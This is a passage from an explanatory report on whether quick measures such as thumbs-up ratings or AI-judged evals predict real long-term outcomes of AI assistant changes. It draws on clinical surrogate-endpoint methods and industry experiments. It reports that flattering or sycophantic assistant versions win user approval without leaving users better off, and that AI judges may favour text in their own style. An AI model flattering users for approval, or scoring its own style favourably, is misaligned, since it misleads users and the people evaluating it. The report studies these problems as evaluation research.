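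The prediction fails because preparation affected both the ratings and the jobs. Randomly assigning people to the two versions doesn't solve this. As Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, random assignment makes the groups comparable, but people who score high on the early measure may still differ from people who score low.

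### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed strict criteria for calling an early measure a surrogate for a final outcome. The measure must predict the outcome, and once researchers know someone's result on it, knowing which treatment that person got must not improve the prediction. In effect, the early measure must capture the treatment's full effect on the outcome.

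Thumbs-up ratings fail this test, as extra heartbeats did in CAST. Among people who gave a thumbs-up, 47% of those who used the old version found a job, compared with 40% of those who used the flattering version.

Testing the condition requires a trial that records both the early measure and the final outcome. A bad measure may pass if the trial is too small to detect the part of the treatment's effect that the measure misses. The result also applies only to the treatments that the trial compared. Prentice thought that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in trials of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in trials of cholesterol drugs. Similarly, a measure that works for changes to an assistant's tone might not work for changes to its memory.

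### The surrogate index

A single early measure rarely captures everything a treatment does. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2019) combines several early measures into one forecast of the late outcome. Researchers use existing records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome to estimate how the measures predict the outcome. In a new trial, they use this relationship to forecast each participant's outcome, then compare the average forecasts of the two groups.

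The method needs three assumptions. The groups in the new trial must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The early measures together must capture the treatment's whole effect, as Prentice required. And the relationship between early and late results must be the same in the old records as in the new trial. This last assumption is hard to meet for AI assistants, since the old records would describe people using an older model.

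Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, which raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The effect was largest early on, at 11.7 points over the first 18 months, so assuming it would last would have overestimated the benefit by more than 80%. The researchers used records from 13,725 people in three other places to learn how the first 18 months of work, earnings and welfare payments predicted employment over nine years. With the resulting index, they estimated the programme's average effect over nine years at 6.1 points.

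With only three months of data, the index gave 1.1 points. The team could tell that 18 months was enough because they already had the nine-year results. They therefore propose building a library of early measures that have matched specific long-term outcomes, so that later studies can reuse those measures.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested a simple surrogate index on 200 experiments at Netflix, using the first 14 days of a measure to forecast its average over 63 days. The forecast and the full result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, whereas always concluding "no clear difference" would have matched the full result about 79% of the time. Using the forecast, Netflix would have launched 65% of the changes that the full results supported launching, and none that they showed to be clearly harmful.

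### Trial-level surrogacy

Trial-level surrogacy means that, across many tested changes, a change's effect on the short measure predicts its effect on the outcome that matters. Each trial counts as one data point. The company in the example could test 20 changes for six months each. If the changes that raised the thumbs-up rate most also raised employment most, the company could use thumbs-ups to judge a similar 21st change.

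Agencies that advise health systems on which treatments to pay for consider this the most important evidence for a surrogate, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment*. It doesn't prove that the early measure is part of how the treatment works, as *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* points out, but a forecast can be useful without that.

A measure can meet Prentice's criterion in every trial and still lack trial-level surrogacy. Suppose half of a company's changes lengthen conversations by adding useful explanations, and the other half lengthen them by making the answers confusing. Within each trial, conversation length might fully account for the effect on learning. But longer conversations mean more learning in half the trials and less in the other half, so the company cannot predict whether a new change improves learning from the fact that it lengthens conversations.

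The main difficulty is getting enough trials. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival*, a study of childhood leukaemia, says the usual method needs at least ten. The study had only two, so it divided them by region into 28 smaller units, which added data points but no new treatments.

Technology companies have larger collections of past experiments. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, used 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to forecast a new experiment's effect at day 55 from its first 20 days. They found past experiments with similar early effects and based the forecast on how those turned out. They chose this method partly because the data violated the surrogate index's assumptions about early and late results.

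Sigerson and colleagues report that early and late effects on platforms rarely point in opposite directions. In one exception, Facebook switched off some of its filters for low-quality content, including clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Flattery from AI assistants could have a similar effect, since, like clickbait, it wins immediate approval without giving people what they came for.

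### When to release a change without a full test

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, turns trial-level surrogacy into a rule for deciding whether to release changes to AI products. Developers usually check a change with an eval, a set of test tasks run before release and often scored by another AI model. The rule uses past changes to estimate the probability that a change with a given eval result will bring a real benefit to the product. The company releases ("ships") the change if the risk of no real benefit is below a chosen limit, drops it if the chance of a real benefit is below the same limit, and otherwise runs a randomized test on users.

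Schultzberg's running example is an invented customer support assistant. The eval measures the share of sample replies that resolve a problem correctly. The real outcome is the share of customers whose problem is resolved without a human taking over and who don't get in touch again within seven days. Past changes raised the eval score by 0.5 percentage points on average and the real outcome by 0.05 points. The squared correlation between the two effects is 0.6, which means that the eval effects account for 60% of the variation in the real ones. With the example's other figures, the forecast is:

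expected real gain = 0.05 + 0.093 × (measured gain − 0.5)

Real gains vary around this forecast with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. If the eval score rises by 1 point, the expected real gain is only about 0.10 points, and there is a 33% risk of no real benefit. To reduce that risk to 5%, the forecast must be about 0.36 points, or 1.645 standard deviations above zero. That requires a measured gain of 3.8 points, more than seven times the average.

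Few changes do that well. The table shows the results of a 5% limit for weaker and stronger links between the eval and the real outcome.

| Squared correlation | Measured gain needed for release | Released | Dropped | Sent to a full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.3 points | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.6 | 3.8 points | 7.1% | 2.5% | 90.4% |
| 0.9 | 2.4 points | 20.3% | 11.1% | 68.6% |

Even an excellent eval would leave more than two-thirds of changes needing a full test. In the running example, a company willing to accept a 10% risk could release changes with a measured gain of at least 2.9 points without a full test, but it would still have to test about 80% of all changes.

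These figures assume that effects follow bell curves, that the next change resembles past ones, and that the company knows the true relationship between the eval and the long-term outcome. In one simulation, a fifth of the changes came from a group in which the eval predicted the long-term outcome poorly. Of the changes released under the rule, 26% had no real benefit, although the limit was 10%.

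### Noise and biased judges

A company has to estimate the squared correlation from past tests, and random error in those tests can make a good eval look like a poor predictor. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects on the eval have a variance of 4 and measurement error adds 1, so 0.8 of the variation the company sees is real. For the customer outcome, the true variance is 0.09 and the error adds another 0.09, so half is real. The company would observe a squared correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 instead of the true 0.6. If it knows how large the errors are, it can subtract their variance and largely recover the true figure.

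Error can also make a useless measure look good when the same people supply both the early measure and the outcome. By chance, one group may include more cheerful people, who give higher ratings and also report less loneliness later. In a simulation where the two errors had a correlation of 0.5, the estimated squared correlation averaged 0.98, although the true value was 0.6. Most trials of assistants have this problem because they collect both measures from the same participants. To address it, Sigerson and colleagues describe randomly splitting each trial's participants and measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

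A biased AI judge is harder to deal with. Suppose the old version of the support assistant gives 6,300 good replies out of 10,000 and the new one gives 6,500, a gain of 2 percentage points. The judge wrongly passes 5% of bad replies from either version. It recognises 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because the new style is unfamiliar. It therefore passes 5,855 of the old replies (5,670 good and 185 bad) and 5,830 of the new ones (5,655 good and 175 bad), which makes the new version look 0.25 percentage points worse when it is actually 2 points better.

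Testing more replies would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. It could correct the error by having people label a sample of replies from both versions. A judge can also be biased in a new version's favour, for example when a model rates text written in its own style. This may have happened when OpenAI's models rated the notes in Korom and colleagues' study.

### A test on news headlines

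Schultzberg tried the method on data from Upworthy, a website that had tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get. Across 183 headline changes, the squared correlation between the effect on this rating and the effect on clicks was only 0.023, even after correction for noise. With a 10% limit, a headline's rating would have had to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale to skip a full test, so all 183 changes needed a full test under the rule.

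The rule worked as intended here because it rejected a poor measure. The result doesn't show that AI judges are useless, since a headline can attract clicks by being unclear. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes another analysis of Upworthy's tests, where the same model predicted clicks directly. The model's raw predictions captured only 39% of the real effect, but a flexible correction based on past tests with human readers brought the estimate close to it. Nobody can check in advance whether such a correction will hold for a new kind of change, and it may stop working when the model is updated.

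Even a perfect forecast of clicks would not show whether readers were better off. Schultzberg's target outcomes include engagement, revenue and resolved tickets, which matter to a company but are only surrogate endpoints for the user. For example, a ticket could count as resolved because the customer gave up in frustration and never wrote back. The Netflix and DoorDash studies have the same limitation, since they forecast the companies' own metrics.

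Chaining surrogates weakens the forecast. Suppose an eval predicts engagement with a squared correlation of 0.6, and engagement predicts well-being with a squared correlation of 0.2. If the eval is related to well-being only through engagement, it predicts well-being with a squared correlation of 0.12.

### How a trusted measure decays

Once a company trusts a short-term measure, its developers will try to raise it, which can break the measure's link to the long-term outcome. Sigerson and colleagues give an example of this "metric gaming". Past experiments might show that changes which raise activity on day 7 also raise it on day 60, because they made the product more useful. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise even though the product is no better. The same could happen to thumbs-ups once flattery earns them more easily than better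 answers do.

Schultzberg's rule can hide this decay because changes with the largest eval gains go straight to users without a full test, and these changes are the most likely to have exploited the eval. Partway through a simulation, the link between eval gains and real benefits broke, and eval gains beyond 2 points came with smaller and smaller real benefits. Under the rule, the simulated company kept releasing about 19 of every 150 proposed changes, and 31% of those had no benefit or did harm, about three times the promised 10%. The company still ran full tests on changes with middling eval results, but monitoring those tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulation runs.

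Random audits can detect this problem. The company runs a full test on a random sample of the changes it would otherwise have released on the eval alone. Because the sample is random, its results represent all the changes released this way. In the running example, these changes should raise the real outcome by an average of 0.38 points, so an average well below that is a warning. When the simulated company audited 40% of such changes, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three or four rounds of changes.

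An audit can't produce results until the outcome it measures is known. For the support assistant, that takes a week. If the outcome were employment after six months, the company would release changes for at least six months before the first audit could show that anything was wrong.

### Has anyone validated a quick measure for assistants?

No collection of assistant trials seems large enough to show whether satisfaction, or any other quick measure, predicts an outcome that matters to users. Sigerson and colleagues mention chatbots only as a case where the same problem may arise. Schultzberg cites a study that compared AI judges' scores with business results across several versions of customer support assistants, but business results are not hard endpoints for users.

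A few of the trials described earlier recorded both users' reactions to different versions of an assistant and their later outcomes. Users approved more of Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic version and Kirk and colleagues' warmer versions, but weren't clearly better off for using them. These results suggest that approval predicts later outcomes poorly, but we can't tell how poorly from two trials that used different ratings and measured different outcomes.

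A proper collection of trials would have to be very large because the effects are small. Suppose the true effects of design changes on loneliness have a standard deviation of 0.05 SD, and each trial compares two versions, with 1,000 people per version. Only a little over half of the variation between the trials' results would then reflect real differences in effect. If the true squared correlation between effects on loneliness and effects on satisfaction were 0.6, 20 such trials (40,000 people) could typically narrow it down only to between 0.06 and 1. With 100 trials (200,000 people), the range would be about 0.3 to 0.9.

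Only a company with a popular assistant could easily do this. It already runs many short experiments, so it could keep some of them going, much like holdout groups, and survey the participants after six months. It should choose these experiments at random. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large, especially if they are harmful, which leaves little evidence about whether a quick measure can detect serious harm.

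Until such a collection exists, measuring the long-term outcome itself early on probably predicts it better than satisfaction does. The experts at the workshop broadly agreed that a better predictor than an early version of the long-term measure is often hard to find. Someone who wants to know how an assistant affects loneliness over a year should ask about loneliness after a month, when relief from the latest chat is less likely to distort the answer. The effect could still fade, as it did in Riverside, so at least some trials would have to run for the full year.
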